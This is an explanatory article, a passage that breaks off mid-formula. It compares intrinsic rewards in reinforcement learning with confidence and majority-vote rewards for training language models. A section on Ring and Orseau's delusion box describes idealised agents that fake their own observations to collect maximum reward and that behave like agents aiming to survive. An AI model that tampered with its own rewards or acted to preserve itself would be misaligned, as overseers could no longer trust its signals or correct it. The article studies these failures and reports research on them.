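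At best, a live reward specifies what the supervisor comes to believe about the agent's work. This matches the intended objective only where her belief is accurate and the agent cannot alter it, as when a robot follows a ball across an open floor in front of her. Lang and colleagues point out that a supervisor who knew the agent's policy exactly, and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, could score it correctly without observing anything. Real supervisors have to rely on observation, and they learn what to look for from behaviour they have already seen. For example, a camera that shows everything relevant about a clumsy robot may miss what it does after a month of training.

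## How can a reward be computed from the agent's own predictions?

A live supervisor is expensive, and an agent can mislead her, so researchers have long looked for rewards that need no supervisor. Many agents carry a model that predicts what they will observe next, and researchers call a reward computed from its predictions an intrinsic reward. Designers often add it to the task's own reward:

r = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

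The weight β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. An agent can also learn from the intrinsic reward alone, and such experiments show most clearly which behaviour that reward favours.

Suppose a robot can move north, south, east or west, and may spend the day in one of four places:

- a corridor that it knows perfectly, where north and south move it along, and east and west only push it against a wall
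- a booth with a screen that shows one of 16 equally likely pictures at each step, whatever the robot does
- a junction where each of the four moves takes it to a different room, after which a lift brings it back for the next move
- a sealed, dark cupboard where no move has any effect

Different intrinsic rewards send the robot to different places.

### Prediction error

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors in 1991, and Pathak and colleagues built a version for neural networks that learn from images in 2017. The reward is the surprise of what the agent observes next:

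r = −log₂ p(next observation, given the current observation and the action)

Here p is the probability that the agent's model gave to the observation. Something the model was certain of has a surprise of 0 bits, and something it gave a chance of 1 in 16 has a surprise of 4 bits. With images, programs usually calculate a squared error instead:

1. The agent takes an action a after observing x, and then observes x′.
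2. The model f has predicted a compressed description of the new observation, φ(x′). The reward is the squared distance between f(x, a) and φ(x′).
3. The model trains on what happened, so the same event earns less next time.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes actions that led to large errors more likely.

When the robot first comes to the junction, it may assign equal probability to each room after any move, so its first visit gives a reward of 2 bits. Once it has learned where each move leads, the reward there is 0, as it is in the corridor and the cupboard. The screen still gives 4 bits per step, so with a discount factor of 0.9, watching it forever has a value of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 bits. The robot therefore ends up in the booth, like the cleaning robot in front of its television.

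How well this works depends heavily on the description φ. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) found that predicting raw pixels worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the errors. Pathak's group had trained φ to infer the agent's action from two successive observations. These "inverse dynamics" features keep mainly the things the agent can affect. Burda and colleagues also tried an untrained network with random weights, which did surprisingly well.

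### Why curious agents score points

Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor a signal that the game had ended. The end-of-game signal can reveal a lot about the task. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

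The curious agents outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. In some games they came close to agents trained on the score. With more computing power, a curious agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros., found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking.

Curiosity can lead an agent to play well without specifying winning because, as Burda and colleagues argue, game designers arrange their games so that progress brings new things to see. In Breakout, each brick the ball destroys leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall of bricks, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. The agent therefore earns more curiosity reward by staying alive.

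Curiosity helps an agent win only when seeking novelty also earns points. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent can do worse than one acting at random. In Pong, Burda and colleagues had one curious agent control both paddles. It learned to prolong rallies that a player trying to win would have ended, and they eventually grew long enough to break the program that ran the game.

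Curiosity works better as a supplement to a reward that designers have chosen to specify the task, because it helps the agent explore far enough to collect that reward. In a nine-room maze with a reward of 1 for reaching the last room, agents without curiosity never reached the goal in any trial, so they had no reward to learn from. Agents with both rewards typically learned to reach it every time.

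### The noisy screen

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Inverse-dynamics features are a weak defence here. They are trained to identify the agent's actions, and a change of channel shows that the agent pressed the button, so they may therefore retain information about the picture.

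*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes the fault as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance and shrinks with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data the agent collects. Prediction error includes both. The same problem can arise without true randomness. An agent whose model is too small to learn how leaves move in the wind will keep earning reward for watching a tree, as it would for watching a noisy television.

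Random network distillation, another method from 2018, gets round part of the problem by not predicting the future at all. It uses two neural networks. One, f, has random weights that never change, and the other, f̂, trains to copy its output on everything the agent observes. The reward is how badly the copy does on the new observation:

r = ‖f̂(x′) − f(x′)‖²

The copy's error is low on familiar observations and high on unfamiliar ones, so the reward measures novelty. In the booth, f̂ eventually learns the right output for all 16 pictures, and the reward falls to 0 even though nobody can predict which picture comes next. But the reward also disappears at the junction once the robot has seen all four rooms, whether or not it has learned which move leads to which room.

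A screen of 100 squares, each randomly black or white, has about 10³⁰ possible pictures instead of sixteen, so the robot will never see the same one twice. The reward then disappears only if f̂ learns to copy f on pictures it was not trained on.

Experiments suggest that the distraction is real. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) placed a noisy television in one room of a small grid world. An agent using random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a given goal. Their success rates hardly reflected this difference, falling by about 11% for the first agent and 8% for the second. The first agent also reached 91% of all states, against 36% for the second, but many of those states differed only in the noise, so the higher figure is weak evidence of better exploration. The goal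 kept the second agent away from the television, so its resistance is little help to a designer who has no goal to give.

Other researchers have tried to filter out the noise. *Mega-Reward* (2019) estimates which parts of the screen the agent controls and masks the rest before measuring novelty. On six hard Atari games with added noise, this mask worked better than the others the researchers tried. Such a mask would cover the screen in the booth, but it might not cover a television that the agent can control with a remote.

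### Information gain and learning progress

The pictures in the booth surprise the robot without teaching it anything. Information gain is a reward that counts only the teaching. It measures how far an observation D moves the agent's beliefs about θ, the way the world works, from p(θ) to p(θ | D). Hou and colleagues write it as

information gain = −log p(D) − (the average of −log p(D | θ) over the agent's new beliefs)

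This is how surprising the observation was, minus how surprising it would have been to someone who already held the new beliefs.

Suppose the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the screen is stuck on picture 1 and a 50% chance that it picks at random from all 16. Picture 7 appears. The robot had given it a probability of ½ × 1/16 = 1/32, so the surprise is 5 bits. The robot now knows that the screen is random, but someone who had known this all along would still have been surprised by 4 bits. The information gain is 5 − 4 = 1 bit. The next picture has a surprise of 4 bits, all due to chance, so the gain is 0 from then on.

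An exact calculation has to keep track of every way the world might work, which is impractical for an agent that learns from images, so researchers use approximations. One is to train several models on the same data and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. In the booth, the models should all come to predict the same average picture, and the disagreement disappears. Another is to reward the improvement in a single model's predictions, which Schmidhuber had also proposed in 1991. Hou and colleagues' version works like this:

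1. The agent's model predicts the next observation, and the program takes the logarithm of its squared error.
2. A separate network estimates the logarithm of the error that the model would have made in this situation before its latest update.
3. The reward is the estimated old value minus the new one.

If the squared error in an unfamiliar room has fallen from 0.08 to 0.02, the reward is ln(0.08/0.02), or about 1.4. At the screen, the error is about the same before and after the update, so the reward averages 0, though a single reward can be higher or lower by chance, depending on the picture. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. This is slightly weaker than their conclusion that the reward rises and falls with information gain, because a less informative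 experience could still earn a larger reward.

The method was tested against competing methods on a simulated car in a valley. The car's possible positions and speeds were divided into 100 regions, and the test counted how many each agent visited. A second version added an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

| Reward | Regions visited without the noise action | With it |
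|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | **67.0%** |
| Disagreement between models | **91.2%** | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus the expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The noise action reduced the learning-progress agent's coverage by about an eighth, and that of the agent with inverse-dynamics features by about six-sevenths. The learning-progress agent's lead over disagreement is less certain, because each figure averages only five runs and the learning-progress results varied a lot between runs. Its resistance to noise also came with a tradeoff, since disagreement and three other methods covered more ground when there was no noise.

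Results in a three-dimensional maze were similar. Hou and colleagues' agent visited the most states on average, 7.6% more than the next best method, but a method that rewards being far from recently visited states did slightly better in the noise-free maze. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues' agent began to score well within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed about 50 million. This is progress on a problem that they still described as open in 2025. However, they tested the agent in games and simulations, and a real house has many more sources of noise than one screen.

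A reward that ignores noise eventually falls to 0. Once the robot has learned the corridor, the junction and the frequencies of the pictures, no place earns any reward, and the robot has no reason to do one thing rather than another. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward faded as the agent finished exploring, then rose sharply when it entered a new region. Learning progress can therefore get an agent to explore, but it can't specify what the agent should do afterwards.

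### Avoiding surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reversed the sign. Their agent earns more for observing what it has already observed often:

r = log p(s)

where s is the new state and p is a distribution fitted to all the states the agent has been in since the episode began. After each step, the program adds the new state and fits the distribution again. The reward for a state therefore depends on the agent's history, so Berseth and colleagues include the fitted distribution and the number of steps so far in what the policy receives. This is the same repair that memory made possible at the conveyor belt.

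The formula rewards familiarity rather than predictability. If the robot paces up and down eight squares of the corridor, spending equal time on each, it can predict every step perfectly, but it earns −3 bits per step because each square makes up only an eighth of its experience. If it leans against the wall all day, it earns 0. At the junction it earns −2 bits if it visits all four rooms equally often, and 0 if it always goes to the same one. At the screen it earns −4 bits per step, and in the cupboard it earns 0 whatever it does. A robot that still makes random moves while it learns would therefore do best in the cupboard.

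Berseth and colleagues accept that their reward can lead to trivial behaviour in a static world, but they argue that the real world is unstable, producing surprises whether or not the agent acts. In a field with changeable weather, an agent can make its days more alike by building a shelter, even though building is unfamiliar at first. In Tetris, blocks keep falling, so an agent can stay in familiar states by clearing rows. Their agents learned to play Tetris, to avoid fireballs in the shooting game Doom and to keep a simulated human body from falling over, all without a reward for the task.

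This evidence has the same weakness as the game scores of curious agents. The researchers deliberately picked unstable environments, and in most of them the task was to survive. Burda and colleagues' agent stayed alive in Breakout because starting again was too familiar. Berseth and colleagues' agent stayed alive in Tetris because a growing pile was not familiar enough. Two opposite rewards can both produce competent play when the game is right, so competent play says little about which goal a reward specifies. (A language model trained to be confident in its own answers has a related reward, and its own version of the cupboard.)

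### The dark room and the reply from expectations

The cupboard problem was a famous objection in neuroscience before anyone built the robot. Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things persist by keeping surprise low, or more exactly by minimizing free energy, an upper bound on surprise. Critics asked why animals don't then find a dark room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, argues that because this option has limited appeal, perception and action must serve some further purpose.

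Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, where Friston answers it by distinguishing two quantities. H(s) is the variability of an agent's sensations, which is close to 0 in a dark room. H(s | m) is the average surprise of those sensations to an agent with a particular model m, which includes the expectations that evolution has built into its body and brain. An animal that expects a rich and changing world finds a dark room very surprising, but some cave-dwelling animals live in the dark and find it unsurprising.

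Suppose the robot's designer fixes its expectations so that darkness has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the 16 pictures share the rest equally. Each step in the cupboard now produces 10 bits of surprise, while each step in front of the screen still produces about 4, so the robot leaves the cupboard for the screen.

Friston's reply works only if the robot's expectations stay fixed. They would not stay fixed if the robot treated them as a record of 1,024 past observations, one of them dark, and kept adding new observations. After 1,024 steps in the cupboard, about half the record would be dark, and darkness would carry a surprise of only 1 bit. The robot would have changed its model to fit the dark instead of leaving. SMiRL's model adapts even more easily because it is built only from the agent's recent experience, so Friston's reply doesn't solve the problem for SMiRL.

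Another objection, from Thornton, is that if an agent may have any expectations, almost any behaviour minimises surprise for some agent, and the principle is true by definition. He imagines four robot cameramen at a football match, who all avoid surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink elephant appears, one crashes into a barrier trying to get a sharper picture, one does nothing, one wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, and one flees. Friston answers that natural selection, or a designer, would keep the version whose average surprise is lowest in its surroundings. Clark doubts that this explains every important feature of a mind, since evolution also depends on accidents of history.

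The reply defeats the simple objection, because an agent with the right fixed expectations will leave the dark room. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls that objection a misunderstanding of the word "surprise", and distinguishes it from the question of why animals look for new things. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as several related worries, including whether the theory can say which surroundings an organism will move towards. The practical difficulty for a robot is that someone has to write its expectations, which evolution has already given to animals, and writing them is another way of specifying the task. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* accordingly calls such expectations prior preferences.

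### Empowerment and skills

Some intrinsic rewards depend on what an agent can control instead of what it can predict. Empowerment measures how much the agent's choice of action can influence what it observes next. For a given place it is

E = the largest possible value of H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The calculation takes how varied the results are when the agent varies its actions, and subtracts how much they still vary once the action is known. It uses the mix of actions that makes this difference largest. A computer can work this out exactly in a small world but has to estimate it with neural networks in a large one.

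At the junction, four moves lead to four rooms, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In the corridor, the robot can go forward, go back or stay where it is, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The cupboard gives 0 because nothing the robot does makes a difference. The screen also gives 0, because knowing the robot's action doesn't make the pictures any easier to predict. Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. If the robot slips at the junction half the time and lands in a random room, empowerment there falls from 2 bits to about 0.45.

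An agent rewarded for empowerment moves towards places with many options and away from dead ends. It then has no reason to use any of those options, so the robot stays at the junction. The formula also counts every distinct result equally. If the owner gives the robot a remote control with 16 buttons, each of which reliably brings up a different picture, the booth offers 4 bits, more than the junction. The robot would then choose the booth, even though it avoids the random screen.

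Skill discovery rewards an agent for learning several behaviours that an observer can tell apart. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, describe the measure as distinguishability to a decoder. The best-known method is DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", which Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2018:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill number z at random, for example from 1 to 4, and gives it to the agent.
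2. The agent acts, using both its observations and z to choose its actions.
3. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state the agent reaches and estimates the probability q(z | s) that the agent was using skill z.
4. The agent's reward is log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. The discriminator trains to guess better.

With four skills, p(z) is ¼. At the junction, each skill can lead to a different room. The discriminator then identifies the skill with certainty, and the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. In the corridor, a single move has only three distinct results, so two skills must share one. The discriminator gives each of these two a probability of ½, so their reward is 1 bit each. The other two skills get 2 bits each, which makes the average 1.5 bits. Over several moves, the four skills could spread out along the corridor and get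 2 bits each as well. In the booth and the cupboard, the discriminator can't distinguish the skills, so it gives each a probability of ¼ and the reward is 0.

The method taught simulated robots to walk and jump without any reward for walking or jumping. But it requires only that the skills differ from each other, so four ways of falling over would satisfy it as well as four ways of walking. A person still has to look through the skills to find one they want.

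The table gives the highest reward per step that a robot without the remote control can earn in each place once it has learned everything it can. The reward from random network distillation is not in bits, but a zero means the same as it does for the other rewards.

| Reward | Corridor | Screen | Junction | Cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0 | **4** | 0 | 0 |
| Random network distillation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
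| Information gain or learning progress | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoiding surprise | **0** | −4 | **0** | **0** |
| Empowerment, one move | 1.6 | 0 | **2** | 0 |
| Skill discovery, four skills, one move | 1.5 | 0 | **2** | 0 |

### Agents that replace their own observations

So far the robot has had to go somewhere to change what it observes. A more capable robot might tape a photograph over its own lens. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which agents would do something like this. They imagined a programmable "delusion box" between an agent and the world, which lets the agent replace its observations with anything it chooses. They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power, each of which has learned that the box probably exists.

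The reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it thinks the box exists with probability P, and expects an average reward of r̄ without using it. Its expected reward per step is more than P if it uses the box and less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) if it doesn't, even if it would get the maximum reward at every step in a world without the box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds if r̄ is 0.5.

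An agent whose goal is to see a certain sequence of observations also uses the box, because faking the sequence is quicker than bringing it about. An agent rewarded for every correct prediction uses the box to produce something simple and predictable, which amounts to building its own dark room. This agent has to stop observing its real environment, whereas the reinforcement learning agent can fake the reward and still observe everything else.

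The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which Ring and Orseau define as one that tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible. The agent wrote the program in the box, so it learns nothing new from the output. The world outside is more complicated than the box, and the agent can learn about it only by observing it without altering its observations.

That conclusion depends on where the unpredictability comes from. Ring and Orseau's agent, which later researchers call entropy-seeking, looks for observations it considers improbable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) both note that this is the same as seeking information gain if the world is deterministic, but that in a random world noise distracts the agent from learning. If the box contained a source of random numbers,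 an entropy-seeking agent might well connect itself to it, while an agent that sought information gain would have no reason to.

Hou and colleagues' car experiment is close to a test of this, although they did not present it as a test. An extra action disconnected the agent from the car and fed it random numbers, like a delusion box that produced only noise. The agent with inverse-dynamics features went from visiting 91% of the regions to 13%, as one would expect if it spent most of its time taking that action. The learning-progress agent, whose reward is closest to information gain, lost the least coverage.

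Ring and Orseau also let the world change the agent's own program. The reinforcement learning agent can collect its maximum reward for as long as its program survives, and in the simple case they analyse, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. The prediction-seeking agent needs to watch for threats to its program, but watching the world leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent becomes more cautious and still avoids deceiving itself.

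They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence. They support this with arguments, giving proofs only where possible, and the agents they describe need more computing power than any machine could have. Even if they are right that such an agent would not tamper with its own observations, because it needs data from the real world, its goal gives it no reason to keep that world in good condition. For example, a robot that had never seen a plate break could learn something by dropping one.

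## What happens when a language model is rewarded for confidence or for predicting text?

Engineers often train language models on maths and programming by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a solution, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer matches a known answer or the code passes its tests, and 0 if not. Somebody has to supply the answers or tests, which is expensive when only experts can write them and may be impossible for unsolved problems. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to do without the answers by computing the reward from the model's own output, using rewards similar to the one that led the robot into the cupboard.

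### Votes, self-certainty and entropy

The simplest replacement for a known answer is a vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, treat a model's most common answer to a question as if it were correct:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to the question, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
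4. A standard algorithm trains the model on 32 of the solutions, and the updated model votes again.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) is so named because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers. Researchers call the reward majority voting, but the winning answer may have far less than half the votes.

Other rewards measure confidence within a single solution. Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a method that rewards self-certainty, or how far these probabilities are from being equal. If the vocabulary has V tokens with probabilities pⱼ, the self-certainty at one step is

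−(1/V) × Σ log(V pⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The token-entropy reward uses the negative of the entropy instead:

Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

In both cases the reward for a solution is the average over all its steps. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the two formulas give these values:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Token-entropy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | −1.39 |
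| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.43 | −0.94 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 | −0.17 |

Neither formula depends on which token is right. Researchers hope that models are usually less confident on problems that are too hard for them, so that more confident solutions are more often correct.

In an early test of self-certainty as a reward, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 maths problems. Its score on MATH-500, a standard maths test, rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% when the researchers used the true answers instead. On a programming test unrelated to the training problems, self-certainty raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on true answers lowered it slightly. Some of these gains may come from learning to write a usable answer at all. A smaller model in the same study produced repetitive text and scored 0% on the programming test before training,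 then wrote coherent code and scored 9.9% afterwards.

Majority voting produced larger gains. Zuo and colleagues used it to raise the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. They also improved the scores of models from other families, with a few exceptions.

### Why confidence grows whether or not the answer is right

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and their limits by sharpening: training makes the model more certain of the answers it already favoured. The argument starts from a common training objective, which is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

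J(π) = E(r) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model writes solution y, π₀(y) is the same probability for the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The term KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's solutions. It is 0 if the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

To find the best policy for a fixed reward, define a new model π* by

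π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never above 0, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

With majority voting, r is 1 for solutions that reach the winning answer and 0 for the rest. The optimum therefore multiplies the probability of every winning solution by e^(1/β) and then rescales everything. If the winning answer starts with a share p of the probability, its new share is

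p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose that p is 40% and β is 1. Then p′ = 0.4 × 2.72 / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6), or 64%. If each later round takes the previous round's model as its reference, the share rises to 83% and then 93%. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If this answer is wrong and the right one started at 35%, the right one would fall to 21%, 10% and 4% over the same three rounds.

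If the reference stayed fixed at the original model instead of being updated each round, the optimum would remain at 64% however long training went on. But in practice a fixed reference offers little protection, because engineers use a much weaker penalty. Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.005, which makes the multiplier e²⁰⁰, so the optimum gives practically all the probability to the winner. When He and colleagues added a penalty of this strength to majority voting, it delayed the collapse described below by only about 40 steps.

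Real training makes one small update per round and does not reach the optimum. He and colleagues prove that the winner's share still converges to 100% under two assumptions:

- The winning answer stays the same in every round.
- Every update is effective. The theorem as stated asks only that each update raise the winner's share, which isn't quite enough, since a share could go from 40% to 45% to 47.5% and so on without ever passing 50%. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum.

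They checked the assumptions on four maths problems, training on one problem at a time with 1,024 solutions per vote. In all four, the leading answer started with between 7% and 15% of the vote, never lost its lead, and reached at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

Votes are usually much smaller than that. In a vote among eight solutions, an answer the model gives 35% of the time will often beat one it gives 40% of the time by luck, and training then reinforces it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats a vote's reliability as varying from question to question with the number of solutions sampled.

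He et al. only sketch a proof for the entropy rewards. Even that sketch does not cover self-certainty, because a solution can score highly on it when the model was not likely to write that solution, though self-certainty still favours concentrated probabilities.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model with no previous training as an assistant, on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on the true answers, as measured on three sets of competition problems. Later the voting reward kept rising while the scores fell, because the model gave the same wrong answers more and more consistently.

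The researchers tried to prevent this collapse by adjusting the randomness of the solutions, the size of each update batch, the penalty and the number of solutions per question, for five confidence rewards. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Combining the most stable settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Some adjustments that seem sensible made things worse. For example, sampling more solutions makes a vote more reliable, but the model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions per question, while with eight it was stable for a full pass.

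The rewards failed in three ways:

- With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined gradually.
- With a reward equal to the probability of the whole solution, answers became very short. This probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, so if each token has a probability of 90%, ten tokens earn 0.35 and a hundred earn 0.00003.
- With the two entropy-based rewards, which average over tokens, the model repeated itself. If a solution has 50 tokens with an average entropy of 1, adding 150 perfectly predictable ones reduces the average to 0.25.

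A language model rewarded for writing predictable text can earn that reward by repeating itself, because a phrase it has already written five times is easy to predict. Similarly, an agent rewarded for predictable observations can earn its reward by staying in a dark cupboard, where little changes.

Another experiment, by He et al., shows sharpening on individual questions. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 MATH-500 problems for 100 rounds, using one of the entropy-based rewards. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two cases that improved, the most confident sampled solution had usually been correct throughout training, even though the model's default answer was wrong at first.

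He and colleagues call the eventual collapse inevitable, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. In their tests, neither self-certainty with a penalty nor majority voting with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B collapsed. That model had already learned from worked solutions, and the majority-vote rewards agreed with the true answers more than 80% of the time throughout. These runs may have been too short, since the most stable setting for Qwen3-1.7B-Base also looked safe at first. But the results show that the starting model matters a great deal, since Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from another family, collapsed by step 40.

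The researchers suggest using this difference to choose models for ordinary training. They measured how many steps each of seven models lasted before fewer than 1% of its rewards agreed with the true answers. The models that lasted longest also gained most from training on true answers. The test needed less than a fifth of the computation of full training. The researchers say it requires no true answers, but the 1% threshold is measured against them, so someone without true answers would need another sign of collapse.

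### Small datasets and unseen problems

Whether the model collapses depends on how many problems it trains on. He and colleagues repeated the majority-voting experiment with between 32 and 16,384 problems, always training for 600 steps. Performance remained stable with 128 problems or fewer, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. Their explanation is that a model can become certain about a few dozen answers without changing much elsewhere. Consistent with this, the model trained on 32 problems moved about half as far from the original as the one trained on 512.

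This makes test-time training a relatively safe use of the reward. When the researchers trained the model on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition, its scores on both those problems and AIME 2024 rose and then levelled off.

More surprisingly, training on wrong answers can help. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, every vote in training produced a wrong label, but the model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. In a smaller test, they trained copies of the model on six problems where the most confident solution was mostly wrong, one problem at a time. All the copies learned to solve two other problems that the model had previously got wrong.

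Those two problems were a favourable choice, because they were the two that had changed from wrong to right in the single-problem runs. The model already tended to be most confident in the right solution to them, so a general push towards its confident solutions may have been enough. The same push would have hurt performance on problems where it was most confident in a wrong solution.

The theorem treats each question separately, so such effects between problems also limit what it can predict. If training only made the model settle on its most common original answer to each question, its final accuracy would equal the share of questions on which the original model's vote was right. Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL exceeds this limit. In He and colleagues' paper, which shares several authors with *TTRL*, votes among 1,024 solutions give 37.3% for one Qwen model and 50.8% for another, while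 single answers after training score 48.9% and 68.1%. (The paper labels these as AIME 2024 results, but the last two figures match the AMC scores in *TTRL*.) For some questions, then, the most common answer must have changed from wrong to right during training. The model may have learned to reason better, or it may have learned to finish its solutions and state its answers in the expected form. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues gives the latter as the source of early gains.

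### Gains from random rewards

If training on wrong answers can improve a model, a higher score is weak evidence that the reward contained useful information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this directly by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right. Shao and colleagues report these gains on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain (percentage points) |
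|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Training on majority-vote rewards gained 27 points, almost as much as training on the true answers. Random rewards achieved most of the same gain, so only about 6 of those points can be credited to the vote.

A reward given at random carries no information, so the improvement must come from the model, the questions or the algorithm. *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to clipping, which removes the incentive for an update to move a token's probability beyond a limit, typically 20% above or below its old value. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit, because that would be 108%, but it can reach the lower limit of 72%. Clipping therefore limits some decreases in the probability of common tokens but no increases. Over many random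 updates, the model does more of what it already did often, which in this model included a helpful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

Other researchers disagree about how much clipping explains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes two rival explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other explanation is that random rewards help strong models in general. The evidence offered for it is that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. The review leaves the question open. It also notes that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse in the original experiments,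 and that the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) finds that clipping with random rewards makes a model more confident, but that more confidence alone isn't enough to improve it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the maths questions with random tokens and kept the rewards random. The results differed greatly depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens. According to the paper, this is because the instruction prompts the model to do something useful, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

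Confidence rewards need to be compared with a random reward on the same model, preferably on a test published after the model. He and colleagues found gains from wrong labels with a Qwen model on tests from 2023 and 2024, which predate the model, so a random reward could have produced part of those gains. The results for TTRL on Llama models are more convincing, because random rewards did little for that family, while TTRL raised the MATH-500 score of Llama-3.1-8B from 48.6% to 63.7%.

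### Attempts to delay the collapse

Much of the work in 2026 has tried to avoid rewarding wrong answers just because they are popular. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote discards everything except the winner. A 60-to-4 vote and a 33-to-31 vote produce the same label, though the second deserves much less trust. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a winner only if the agreement is strong, and adds negative labels to steer the model away from unpromising answers. This should reduce the damage from narrow votes, but it does not help when nearly all the solutions share the same wrong answer.

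Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*, instead reward rare answers while the model is unsure. They give the example of a problem whose answer is 13, where the model's most common answer is 4, so majority voting rewards every 4 and no 13. Their reward for a solution is

C × (1 if it agrees with the majority, otherwise 0) + (1 − C) × tanh(−log w)

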